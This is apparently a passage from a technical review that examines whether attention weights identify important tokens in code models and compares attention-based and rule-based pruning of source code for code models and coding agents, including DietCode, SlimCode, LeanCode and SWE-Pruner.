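The scores so far use only the attention weights. But each weight multiplies a value vector, and if that vector is short, even a large weight adds little to the head's output. Suppose that in both heads of the opening example the value vector of `(` has length 0.1 and the other three have length 1. Multiplying the mean weights by these lengths gives 0.10 for `return`, 0.0325 for `(`, 0.50 for `name` and 0.075 for `;`. The top two are now `name` and `return`, and `(` drops from second place to last.

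Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a general score. A head multiplies the incoming vector $x_j$ by a value matrix $W^V$, adds a constant $b^V$, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$. Its output for token $i$ is therefore a weighted sum of transformed vectors, and the length of each term measures how much token $j$ contributed:

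$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O,\qquad s_{ij}=\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$$

They tested this on BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT largely follows, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ typically differed from their average by about 22%, so the factor of ten in the example is extreme, although in one head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. More important for a ranking, certain tokens tended to have shorter vectors when their weights were larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token that BERT puts after each passage, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for commas and periods, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. These special tokens and punctuation marks had very large weights but generally contributed little. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though their weights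 were no different.

Saad and Sharma repeated the analysis with CodeBERT on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. CLS and the end token again had the highest average weights but contributed less than identifiers and "special symbols", which presumably include brackets and semicolons. So the bracket in the example is more like CLS than like an average bracket in CodeBERT.

They also checked which score better follows the structure of the code by counting how often two tokens with a score above 0.3 had the same parent in the syntax tree. In layer 2, the best head reached 83.4% with the new score and 54.8% with plain weights. In layer 12, it reached 48.1% and 37.4%, while in layer 3 the plain weights did slightly better. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Anand and colleagues point out, a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of attention weights, and a head can do well on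 such a test just by attending to the next token, which is nearly always a syntactic relative. Agreement with the syntax tree also doesn't show that a token matters for the answer.

Multiplying by length corrects a clear error in the weights and takes little extra computation. *DepthKV* (2026) describes a simpler version for language models, which multiplies the total attention a token receives by the length of its value vector. Neither version accounts for direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out would both score high.

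### Mixing between layers

From the second layer on, attention weights apply to vectors that already combine information from several tokens, so the weight on position $j$ may be mostly a weight on information from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input.

The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one table $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$. Since a layer adds its attention output to the vector already there, rollout mixes the table half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token keeping its own vector. It then multiplies the layers together:

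$$A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R^{(1)}=A^{(1)},\qquad R^{(\ell)}=A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)}$$

The CLS row of $R^{(L)}$ then has one score for each input token.

Suppose that in the second layer of a two-layer model, the CLS query gives 0.8 of its attention to `(` and 0.2 to `name`. In the first layer, `(` gives 0.9 to `name` and 0.1 to itself, and every other token attends only to itself. The bracket's raw weight in the second layer is four times that of `name`. In rollout, however, `name` scores higher. It receives $0.1\times1$ directly and $0.4\times0.45$ through the bracket, 0.28 in total, while the bracket receives $0.4\times0.55=0.22$. The remaining 0.5 stays with CLS. Nearly half of the 0.4 that the model took from the bracket's position, 0.18, had come from `name`.

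The second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between CLS and each input token. In the example, `name` gets 0.5 and the bracket 0.4. Together these exceed what the pipes could carry at once, because the method computes each token's flow separately and both can use the same pipe. Flow therefore distinguishes between tokens less sharply than rollout does. It also takes far more computation, growing with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

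Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention scores of CLS. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
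|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw weights from the last layer, the kind LeanCode uses, did much worse than those from the first. This supports Huber and colleagues' choice, and a first-layer score would also take little compute per input, since it needs only one layer. But this task is an easy case, because a single noun usually determines the answer. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a larger model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, this time comparing the scores with the output's sensitivity to small changes in each token's vector. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

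Rollout corrects for mixing but still leaves out value vectors and the small network that follows each attention step. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

### Attention sinks

The weights from a query have to add up to one even if nothing in the input is useful to it. Many models put the surplus on a token that carries little information, which researchers call an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, give a common criterion, by which token $j$ is a sink if it receives far more attention than the average token:

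$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}>\tau\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ik}$$

The right-hand side is $\tau$ because the rows sum to one. A token can receive at most $n$ in total, so with the survey's example value of 1,000, no token could count as a sink in a program of fewer than 1,000 tokens. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Su and colleagues add that a token with high attention is a sink only if it also contributes little.

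In BERT, the sinks are CLS in the early layers, the separator in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the deep layers. Together they often receive more than half of a head's attention. In large language models, the sink is mostly the first token, but periods and line breaks can also be sinks. Source code is full of such delimiters, and Zhang and colleagues found high attention on `}` and `;`. They suggested that CodeBERT needs these symbols because they mark the ends of statements and blocks. The symbols may instead be acting as sinks, but Saad and Sharma's results count against this explanation, because special symbols also contributed more than CLS.

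In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that, for a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the start token in front of the text. In a smaller model, Gemma 7B, they examined a head that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks like the start token are useful because they keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together. When they removed the start token from Gemma's input, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the start token present.

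Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are empty. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to predict a text's topic from the vector at a single position. They did no better than guessing among the four topics at the positions that received the most attention. The positions that did reveal the topic received about a thousandth as much attention. They had only 64 texts, so the exact accuracies are rough, but a thousandfold difference in attention is unlikely to be due to chance. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process images and text in which the sink carries information about the whole input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over whether the sink absorbs unneeded attention or stores information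 the model uses later.

A sink on CLS or a start token is easy to handle when ranking program tokens, since nobody wants to prune those tokens and they can be left out. The attention on the remaining tokens may be a small part of the total. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), about 83% of the decoder's attention to the input went to the end token and only 12% to content words. If LeanCode's decoder scores behave similarly, they rank the program using a small share of the attention. Rescaling that share to add up to one makes the ranking worse in one way, because a head that put 99% of its weight on the sink, and so did almost nothing, then counts as much as an active one.

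The sink is harder to exclude when it is part of the program. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models, most of the attention moved with it. Qwen-2.5-3B adds no start token, and its sink is whatever token comes first. In a Java method, that could be `public` or `@`, which would then rank at the top regardless of its role in the prediction. Excluding the first position does not always remove the sink. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in language models that fill in text in any order, sinks move around and often fall on white space. These sinks also have the shortest value vectors, so a score that includes vector length should rank them lower.

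Some newer models have a gate on each attention head's output. The gate lets the head output nothing, which removes the need for an attention sink. The raw attention weights of these models may be easier to interpret, but their rankings are not directly comparable with those from ungated models.

### Position in left-to-right models

CodeBERT and the encoder of CodeT5 let every token attend to every other. In most large language models, a query can attend only to its own position and earlier ones, so the first token of a program can receive attention from all $n$ queries, and the last token only from itself.

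This matters for methods that save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of tokens with low scores. A method called H2O adds up all the attention a token has received. Suppose the model attends equally to every token it can see in `return`, `(`, `name`, `;`. The first query gives all its weight to `return`, the second gives one half to each of two tokens, and so on. The sums are

$$s_j=\sum_{i=j}^{4}\frac1i:\qquad 2.08,\quad 1.08,\quad 0.58,\quad 0.25$$

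The first token scores eight times as high as the last, although the model spread its attention evenly. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that, under simple assumptions, the expected score falls with each position. According to *ZipCache* (2024), the method therefore gives low scores to a question at the end of a prompt, and discarding those tokens badly damages the answer.

*ZipCache* divides each sum by the number of queries that could attend to the token. In the example this gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, which is better but still biased, because early queries spread their weight over fewer tokens. *AhaKV* adds up only the nearest $r$ rows, so that every score has the same number of terms. *Compactor* (2025) computes the weights as if every token could attend to every other. This gives all four tokens a score of 1, but these are not the weights the model used.

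Counting explains only part of the early tokens' advantage. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the advantage also grows with depth, because later layers attend to vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens, and that common ways of encoding position only partly offset it. Early tokens may therefore actually influence the output more, and a score corrected for position would then understate their influence. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow have the same bias in left-to-right models unless one first adjusts for how much each token can attend to. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to such a model, much of the score fell on the last two patches of an image, possibly also because of the limit on what each query can attend to.

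In source code, the position effect is hard to separate from the effect of content because the signature, which scored highest in both DietCode and LeanCode, comes first in a method. CodeBERT has no left-to-right restriction, so the position effect cannot explain the signature's high scores in that model. In a left-to-right model, a high score could reflect the signature's content, its position or both. One could test this by placing other code before the method and checking whether the signature keeps its rank.

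## Removing low-ranked tokens to meet a length budget

Zhang and colleagues estimated that SIVAND would take over 30,000 hours, based on a sample of 50 functions that took 104 minutes for Java and 77 minutes for Python. Their own method, DietCode, can shorten 10,000 functions in two minutes.

DietCode looks up scores computed in advance and removes low-ranked tokens until the program fits a length budget. It is much faster because it never queries the model while removing tokens.

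How well a model does on pruned code depends on whether it was trained on pruned code. Some researchers fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and test it on pruned programs, which reduces the computation needed for training and lets the model adapt to shortened code. Others fine-tune on full programs and prune only the test programs. With a finished model such as GPT-4o, researchers can usually prune only the input. We can't infer much about one set-up from scores in the other, so the set-up is given with each result below.

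### DietCode: choosing statements, then deleting tokens

DietCode first chooses whole statements. It treats the choice as a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items and each item is either in or out. The items are the program's statements. A statement $s$ takes up as much room as it has tokens, $|s|$, and its value $v(s)$ depends on $a(s)$, the average attention score for statements of its type. With a budget of $L$ tokens, DietCode looks for the set $K$ of statements that maximizes

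$$\sum_{s\in K} v(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s\in K}|s|\;\le\; L+\max_{s}|s|$$

The capacity exceeds the budget by the length of the longest statement, which leaves some tokens to trim afterwards.

Using the attention scores directly as values would favor short statements. A method signature of eight tokens has a score of 0.00411, or about 0.0005 per token. A `case` statement of three tokens has 0.00232, or about 0.0008 per token, so it would be the better buy even though `case` statements score lowest of all types. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiply them by length:

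$$v(s)=|s|\cdot\frac{a(s)-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

A statement's value per token is now its rescaled score, and short statements have no advantage.

DietCode then takes the lowest-scored statement it has kept, deletes the lowest-scored token in it, and repeats this until $L$ tokens remain.

Zhang and colleagues show both phases on a Java method, `readFile`, that opens a file and returns its content. The method has 118 tokens, and they set a budget of 60. The longest statement has 18 tokens, so the capacity is 60 + 18 = 78 tokens.

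| Part of `readFile` | After choosing statements | After trimming tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, `return content;` and the calls that open, read and close the file | kept | kept |
| Declaration of the array `chars` | deleted | |
| Body of the `catch` block; `if` statement in the `finally` block | deleted | |
| `String content = null;` | kept | deleted |
| Header of the `catch` block | kept | deleted |
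| `FileReader reader = null;` | kept | cut to `FileReader` |
| **Length in tokens** | **77** | **60** |

The result would not compile, because it reads data into `chars`, which is no longer declared, and leaves the word `FileReader` alone on a line. But it keeps the method's name, the file operations and the returned variable, which are very useful to a search or summarization model.

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested models on pruned code. They compared DietCode with two simpler methods. Random dropout deletes tokens at random, and frequency filtering keeps the tokens most common in the whole corpus. The table shows the Java results at 60% of the original input length. For the "full input" column, they trained and ran the models on unpruned code.

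| Task and model | Full input | DietCode | Random dropout | Frequency filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code search, CodeBERT (MRR) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Code search, CodeT5 (MRR) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Summarization, CodeBERT (BLEU-4) | 18.95 | 17.29 | 15.63 | 16.13 |
| Summarization, CodeT5 (BLEU-4) | 20.46 | 19.25 | 17.65 | 18.74 |

For CodeBERT code search, pruning cut fine-tuning from 20.8 hours to 11.1 and testing from 3.2 hours to 1.8. DietCode did best of the three methods in every row, but random dropout is the more informative comparison. Deleting tokens at random lowered CodeBERT's MRR by only 0.06, and choosing them by attention halved that loss. The benefit was smaller in Python, where CodeBERT scored 0.84 on full input, 0.81 with DietCode and 0.80 with random dropout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Python has fewer auxiliary tokens such as brackets, so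 attention is spread more evenly and is less useful for ranking tokens.

Cutting inputs to "60% of the length" also removed fewer tokens than the phrase suggests. In code search, it means a limit of 120 tokens instead of 200, and a function already within the limit needs no pruning. `readFile`, with 118 tokens, would have stayed unchanged. Java functions in this kind of search data average about 113 tokens, so a typical function probably lost few tokens or none, and the long ones lost the most.

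Zhang and colleagues also ran each phase alone, again fine-tuning and testing on pruned code. Choosing statements without trimming tokens gave an MRR of about 0.68 at 60% length, no better than random dropout. One reason is that whole statements rarely add up to the exact budget, so the pruned code is often too long or too short. Trimming tokens without choosing statements first did even worse as the programs got shorter. In code search, then, the token scores alone apparently did not beat random dropout, and DietCode's advantage came from using both phases.

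### SlimCode: a fixed order instead of attention

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Is the Best*, objected to using attention at all. They argue that a model's attention depends on its design and training data, which are unrelated to the program being shortened, and that switching models should not change which tokens are removed. As evidence, they computed DietCode's token scores with both CodeBERT and CodeT5 and found a rank correlation of only 0.43 between the 1,000 highest-scored tokens from each.

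This shows that DietCode's scores don't carry over from one model to another, so anyone who changes models has to compute them again. The scores may still be right for the model they were computed from. If CodeBERT and CodeT5 get their answers from different tokens, their best rankings should differ too.

SlimCode, the alternative from Wang and colleagues, gives every token one of eight priorities according to its role in the program. They derived the order from experiments in which they removed one category of token at a time. Names in the method signature have the highest priority, followed by identifiers elsewhere, the remaining tokens of method calls and control structures, and symbols such as brackets and operators. Everything else comes last. SlimCode deletes from the lowest priority upwards, and from left to right within a priority, until the program fits the budget. Symbols make up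 about half of all tokens in the Java data, so they and the leftover category accounted for more than 95% of SlimCode's deletions. DietCode also deleted many identifiers.

The table compares the methods on Java code search. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested CodeBERT on pruned code. When they used full code for both fine-tuning and testing, the MRR was 0.743.

| Tokens removed | Random | DietCode | SlimCode |
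|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.740 |
| 20% | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| 30% | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.734 |
| 40% | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.719 |

SlimCode lost almost no performance, even at the 50% setting. For summarization with CodeBERT in the same set-up, it scored 18.63 at that setting, compared with 17.67 for DietCode and 18.58 for the full code. In code search, DietCode beat random deletion by 0.03 at 40% removal, the same margin that Zhang and colleagues had found, but random deletion was slightly better at 10% and 20%.

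The comparison seems to put random removal at a disadvantage. As Wang and colleagues describe it, random removal deleted the stated percentage of tokens from every function, while SlimCode shortened only functions that exceeded the budget. At the 50% setting, the budget was 100 tokens, so a 113-token function lost 56 tokens under random removal but only 13 under SlimCode. DietCode presumably used the same budget as SlimCode. If so, part of DietCode's lead over random removal at the higher settings comes from deleting fewer tokens.

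SlimCode is also faster than DietCode. It pruned about 900,000 training functions in 17 to 21 minutes, while DietCode took 6 to 9 hours, mostly to solve the knapsack problem. These times don't include running the model over the training data, which DietCode must also do to get its scores.

### LeanCode: attention again, token by token

A year later, four of the SlimCode researchers took the opposite position. In the LeanCode paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's own attention scores are the better guide, because tokens that look important to people may not be the ones the model uses. They attribute DietCode's weak results to the way it calculated and used attention. LeanCode averages a token's scores within each type of statement, using the attention that feeds the model's answer.

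LeanCode also drops the knapsack, since deleting a whole statement can remove important tokens along with unimportant ones. For a program of $n$ tokens and a removal ratio $r$, it chooses which tokens to delete ($x_i=1$) by solving

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i=rn,\quad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

where $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. Every deletion counts the same towards the total, so the solution is simply to delete the $rn$ tokens with the lowest scores. Unlike SlimCode's budget, the ratio applies to every program, however short.

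Wang and colleagues show how this changes a method that computes a Bessel function when 30% of the tokens are removed. The result depends on whether the scores come from code search or summarization. In one version, the line `if (n == 1) return Y(x);` becomes `if(n) return Y(x);`, and in the other it becomes `() return Y();`. Both versions keep the signature and the return statements. The search version keeps more of the loop and the arithmetic, whose variable names might match words in a query.

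For their comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on full code and pruned only the test programs. The table shows CodeBERT's MRR on Java code search, which was 0.726 with full test programs.

| Tokens removed | DietCode | SlimCode | LeanCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.663 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| 20% | 0.598 | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| 30% | 0.529 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| 40% | 0.502 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
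| 50% | 0.429 | 0.594 | 0.688 |

With up to 20% of tokens removed, SlimCode did as well as LeanCode without using attention scores. From 30% on it fell behind, and at 50% the gap was almost 0.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SlimCode's eight priorities. Many tokens share a priority, so once the obvious candidates are gone, SlimCode has no good basis for choosing among the rest, while LeanCode can still rank them. Results were similar for CodeT5 in summarization, also fine-tuned on full code and tested on pruned code. At 50% removal it scored 18.46 with LeanCode, 14.53 with SlimCode and 14.27 with DietCode, compared with 20.55 on full code.

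These results are the best evidence that an attention ranking can be useful for pruning. But LeanCode differs from DietCode in which attention it uses, how it averages the scores and how it deletes tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped. The comparison also lacks a random baseline, so it is unclear whether DietCode's 0.429 is better or worse than the score from deleting half the tokens at random.

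Removing half the tokens cut CodeBERT's running time by only 37% on the search task and 24% on summarization. LeanCode took about 47 minutes to prune the 900,000 training functions, roughly twice as long as SlimCode.

### Trying the pruned code on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Both teams also gave pruned functions to a large model that they could not fine-tune. They used 400 pairs of a function and a description and asked the model whether each description matched its function. Half the pairs were mismatched, so guessing would be right half the time. The LeanCode experiment used GPT-4o and pruned the functions with scores from CodeT5, while the SlimCode experiment used the older GPT-4. The table shows the share of correct answers with half the tokens removed. These are all test-only results, since neither model was trained on the pruned code.

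| Pruning method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.63 | not tested |
| DietCode | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| SlimCode | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| LeanCode | not tested | 0.81 |

The three methods nearly tied with GPT-4o. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.02 with 400 pairs, and the order changed with the removal ratio. At 20% removal, DietCode was ahead with 0.81. Summarization results were also close, with BLEU-4 scores between 9.7 and 10.7 at 50% removal, compared with 10.6 on full code. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been trained on similar data and can pick out the crucial tokens itself. The simplest explanation is that a strong model can work with almost any sensible selection of tokens, so the choice of ranking matters less.

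The GPT-4 results contradict this, since DietCode scored barely above guessing and below random deletion. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the GPT-4o prompt described the code as incomplete and the GPT-4 prompt did not. A model that isn't told about the deletions could reasonably classify a garbled function as not matching its description. The GPT-4 scores are also erratic. SlimCode's rose from 0.74 at 40% removal to 0.87 at 50%, and it's hard to see how deleting more tokens could have caused that.

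The savings on a bill would be modest. Removing half of the code tokens with LeanCode reduced total tokens in the GPT-4o search experiment by about a quarter, because the instructions, the description and the model's answer stayed about the same length.

### Why pruned code sometimes scores higher

In some of these experiments, models scored slightly higher on pruned programs than on full ones. In the test-only comparison, CodeBERT's MRR was 0.726 on full code and 0.731 after SlimCode had removed 10% of the tokens. There is a simpler explanation for the higher scores than that the deleted tokens had been distracting the model.

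A model has a fixed input window, and tokens beyond its limit are cut off. CodeBERT's window holds 512 tokens, so it receives only the first 512 tokens of a 700-token function. The missing 188 may include the return statement. Deleting 30% of the tokens from the whole function first leaves 490, which all fit. The model then loses some brackets and semicolons from the beginning of the function but receives the end, which was cut off when it was given the "full" program.

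The LeanCode results fit this explanation. A pruned score exceeded the full one on the search data, which includes functions of several thousand tokens. On the summarization data, where no function is longer than 512 tokens, CodeBERT and CodeT5 always scored lower on pruned code. GPT-4o sometimes scored slightly higher on pruned functions from the same data, but truncation cannot explain this because functions of that length easily fit into its window. The SlimCode experiments fine-tuned and tested on pruned code, with a limit of only 256 tokens for summarization. Pruned code sometimes scored higher on that task, but by less than 0.1 BLEU-4 points. The truncation effect is therefore probably real but small on these datasets, since most functions fit into the window.

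When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on pruned code, SlimCode did better at 30% removal (0.734) than at 20% (0.721). They suggest that deleting more symbols made room for more informative tokens. But in the algorithm they print, SlimCode always deletes in the same order, so the 140 tokens it keeps at 30% are all among the 160 it keeps at 20%, and no new tokens can enter. Chance variation between the two training runs seems just as likely an explanation.

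The effect matters when researchers use pruning to test which tokens a model needs. An unchanged score could mean that the deleted tokens were unimportant, or that the newly admitted ones made up for their loss. Using only programs that fit in the window before pruning removes this ambiguity.

### Pruning for coding agents

By 2026, research on pruning code had moved from single functions to coding agents, which read whole files while they work on a problem. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 76% of its tokens to read files and directories on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. What the agent reads also stays in its context, so the same lines are part of its input again at every later step.

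Xiaodong Gu worked on both DietCode and SWE-Pruner, but SWE-Pruner doesn't rank tokens by attention. When the agent opens a file, it can add a question, such as "How is authentication handled?". A separate small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then gives each token a score $s_t$ for its relevance to the question. SWE-Pruner averages the scores over each line $\ell$ and keeps the line if the average is above 0.5:

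$$\frac{1}{|\ell|}\sum_{t\in \ell}s_t>0.5$$

The same file can lose different lines depending on what the agent is looking for, whereas DietCode, SlimCode and LeanCode shorten a program the same way for every query. The method also has no length budget, so it can remove almost all of a file that contains nothing relevant. The small model learned from about 61,000 examples in which a larger model had marked the lines that answer a question.

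Deleting whole lines is meant to keep the syntax valid. The table shows how often code still parsed after different kinds of pruning in a code-completion task with long Python files.

| Method | Unit it deletes | Code that still parses |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 98.5% |
| LLMLingua-2, a trained keep-or-delete classifier | token | 0.29% |
| Selective Context, which deletes predictable tokens | token | 12.4% |
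| Random | token | 49.6% |
| Retrieval of the most relevant functions | function | 92.3% |
| Retrieval, then random deletion | line | 78.2% |
| Retrieval, then SWE-Pruner | line | 87.3% |

Token-level pruning breaks code far more often, but the exact figures should be compared with some caution because the methods probably didn't delete equal amounts. Randomly deleting a sizable share of a long file should break it nearly every time, so the random method's rate of 49.6% suggests that it removed rather little.

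Whether broken syntax harms the result is a separate question. On the same completion task, with a target of one-eighth of the original length, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced the exact next line in 13.0% of cases with LLMLingua-2 and 31.0% with SWE-Pruner. It did so in 40.5% of cases with the full file and 13.5% with no file, so the tokens that LLMLingua-2 kept did not help it predict the line exactly. The model had not been trained on pruned code.

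Wang and colleagues also blame broken syntax for LLMLingua-2's results with a coding agent, but the evidence here is weaker. On 50 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, the agent solved 31 without pruning, 32 with SWE-Pruner and 27 with LLMLingua-2. It also solved only 27 with LongCodeZip, which selects code by its structure and whose output parsed 89% of the time in the completion test, so syntax can't be the whole explanation. With 50 issues, a difference of four or five may also be chance.

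Across all 500 issues, SWE-Pruner reduced token use by 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 38% with GLM-4.6. The number of solved issues rose slightly, from 353 to 360 with Claude and from 277 to 283 with GLM. Here too, SWE-Pruner changed only the input to the agents' models, not the models themselves. Part of the reduction in tokens came from the agents taking fewer steps, 18% fewer with Claude and 26% fewer with GLM.

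### Reading the agent's own hidden states

SWE-Pruner needs a second model and a question from the agent for every file. In a follow-up, *SWE-Pruner Pro*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agent's model already holds the information needed to decide which lines to keep. They took the hidden states, the vectors that the last layer produces for each token, as the model read a command's output. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had labeled each line as worth keeping or not. Given one line of each kind, a linear classifier on these vectors would score the one worth keeping higher 83% of the time.

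SWE-Pruner Pro replaces the linear classifier with a small network that decides whether to keep each token, and a line stays if the network votes to keep most of its tokens. The agent's model doesn't change. After the model reads the full output once and chooses its next step, the shortened version replaces the original in the agent's history.

Scores computed on the current input can't save work on a single prediction, because the model has already read the input by the time they are available. But an agent keeps the same text in its context for dozens of further steps, so shortening the text after the first reading saves work on those steps. In a test on 144 agent runs, the extra processing added 8.4% to the time the model spent generating text.

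Wang and colleagues ran both pruners on SWE-Bench Verified with two models that they did not fine-tune on pruned text.

| Model and method | Issues solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, no pruning | 326 | |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-Pruner | 347 | +14.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-Pruner Pro | 345 | +7.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, no pruning | 341 | |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-Pruner | 320 | −8.0% |
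| Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-Pruner Pro | 335 | −13.5% |

With SWE-Pruner, the agent resolved 21 more issues using one model and 21 fewer using the other. With MiMo-V2-Flash, pruning increased the token count because the agent took more steps. The consistent savings in the original SWE-Pruner experiments therefore don't extend to every model. SWE-Pruner Pro did better on tasks where the agent only has to answer questions about a codebase. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it cut tokens by 35% and 39% on two such benchmarks without lowering answer quality.

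The labels mark the lines Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected to keep, given the agent's next step. Nobody checked line by line whether a deletion changed what the agent did, so the hidden states do not show which lines the agent's model relies on.

Some methods for handling long prompts still use attention scores. H2O uses them to choose which stored keys and values to discard, ZipCache to choose which to store with fewer bits, and *AttentionRAG* (2025) to prune retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues mention *AttentionRAG* as a token-level method in both papers, but they didn't test it, DietCode, SlimCode or LeanCode on their agents. Their results therefore don't show whether a good attention ranking, averaged over lines and computed on the current input, could match a trained pruner.

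## Measuring the overlap between attention-selected and retained tokens

The pruning experiments evaluated attention rankings by average scores over a test set, which don't show whether a ranking identifies the tokens the model relied on for a particular prediction. A more direct test is to reduce a single program while keeping the prediction the same, then count how many of the retained tokens also have high attention scores. Rabin and colleagues did this with Code2Vec, Code2Seq and the Transformer that finds misused variables, but not with their fourth model, the recurrent network, because it has no attention.

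### Counting shared tokens

For each program, Rabin and colleagues took three steps:

1. Reduce the program with SIVAND. Let $R$ be the set of retained tokens and $k$ their number.
2. Take the set $A$ of the $k$ tokens in the original program with the highest attention scores.
3. Divide the number of tokens in both sets by $k$.

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|R|}$$

Delta debugging cut `i++; return items.size;` to two tokens, `items size`. If `items` and `return` had the two highest attention scores in the full snippet, the overlap would be 50%.

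The Transformer assigns attention weights to tokens, though Rabin and colleagues don't explain how they combined the weights from its six layers and eight heads. Code2Vec and Code2Seq assign weights to paths through the syntax tree, so for these models they collected $k$ distinct nodes, starting with the path with the highest weight.

In `x = 7; y = x;`, suppose that the heaviest path runs from the first `x` to `7` and the next from `y` to the second `x`. Each path consists of its two end tokens and the inner nodes between them:

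| Path | Nodes |
|---|---|
| `x` to `7` | `x`, name expression, assignment, integer literal, `7` |
| `y` to `x` | `y`, name expression, assignment, name expression, `x` |

The first path contributes five nodes. If nodes at different places in the tree count separately, the second path adds five more, making ten. If nodes with the same label count as one, the second path adds only `y`, making six. With $k=7$, counting by place exceeds the limit unless collection stops partway along the second path, while counting by label requires a third path. Rabin and colleagues say only that the attention set had "almost the same size" as the reduced program.

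### A large overlap or a poor correlation?

The table shows the overlap for programs that the models got right.

| Model | Programs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 1,000 | 21.43% | 63.97% | 93.33% |
| Code2Seq | 1,000 | 36.84% | 72.57% | 95.00% |
| Transformer | 2,000 | 41.67% | 85.85% | 100% |

With the Transformer, the two sets were identical for more than 550 of the 1,000 functions without a bug. For most of the functions with a bug, the overlap was above 80%.

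Rabin and colleagues conclude that the tokens selected by attention and those kept by reduction overlap substantially. But in discussing the `onCreate` example, they write that Code2Vec's attention correlates poorly with essential tokens, and they repeat this criticism in their 2022 paper on tree-based reduction. By contrast, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, cite the experiment's large overlap as evidence that attention can explain predictions.

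Rabin and colleagues used the overlap to check SIVAND. They assumed that attention captures the important features, so a large overlap would mean that SIVAND retains them. Paltenghi and colleagues instead use the reduced programs to support attention. Overlap alone can't support both conclusions, because each assumes that the other method identifies the important features.

### What a random selection would score

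If $k$ tokens are selected at random from a program of $n$, each retained token has a probability of $k/n$ of being selected, so the expected overlap is also $k/n$. This is high when the reduction removes few tokens. Code2Vec's programs had about 76 tokens on average. SIVAND removed 62.39% of them, leaving about 29, so a random selection of 29 tokens would have an expected overlap of about 38%.

One can correct for this by asking how much of the distance between chance and a perfect match the ranking covers:

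$$\kappa=\frac{\text{overlap}-k/n}{1-k/n}$$

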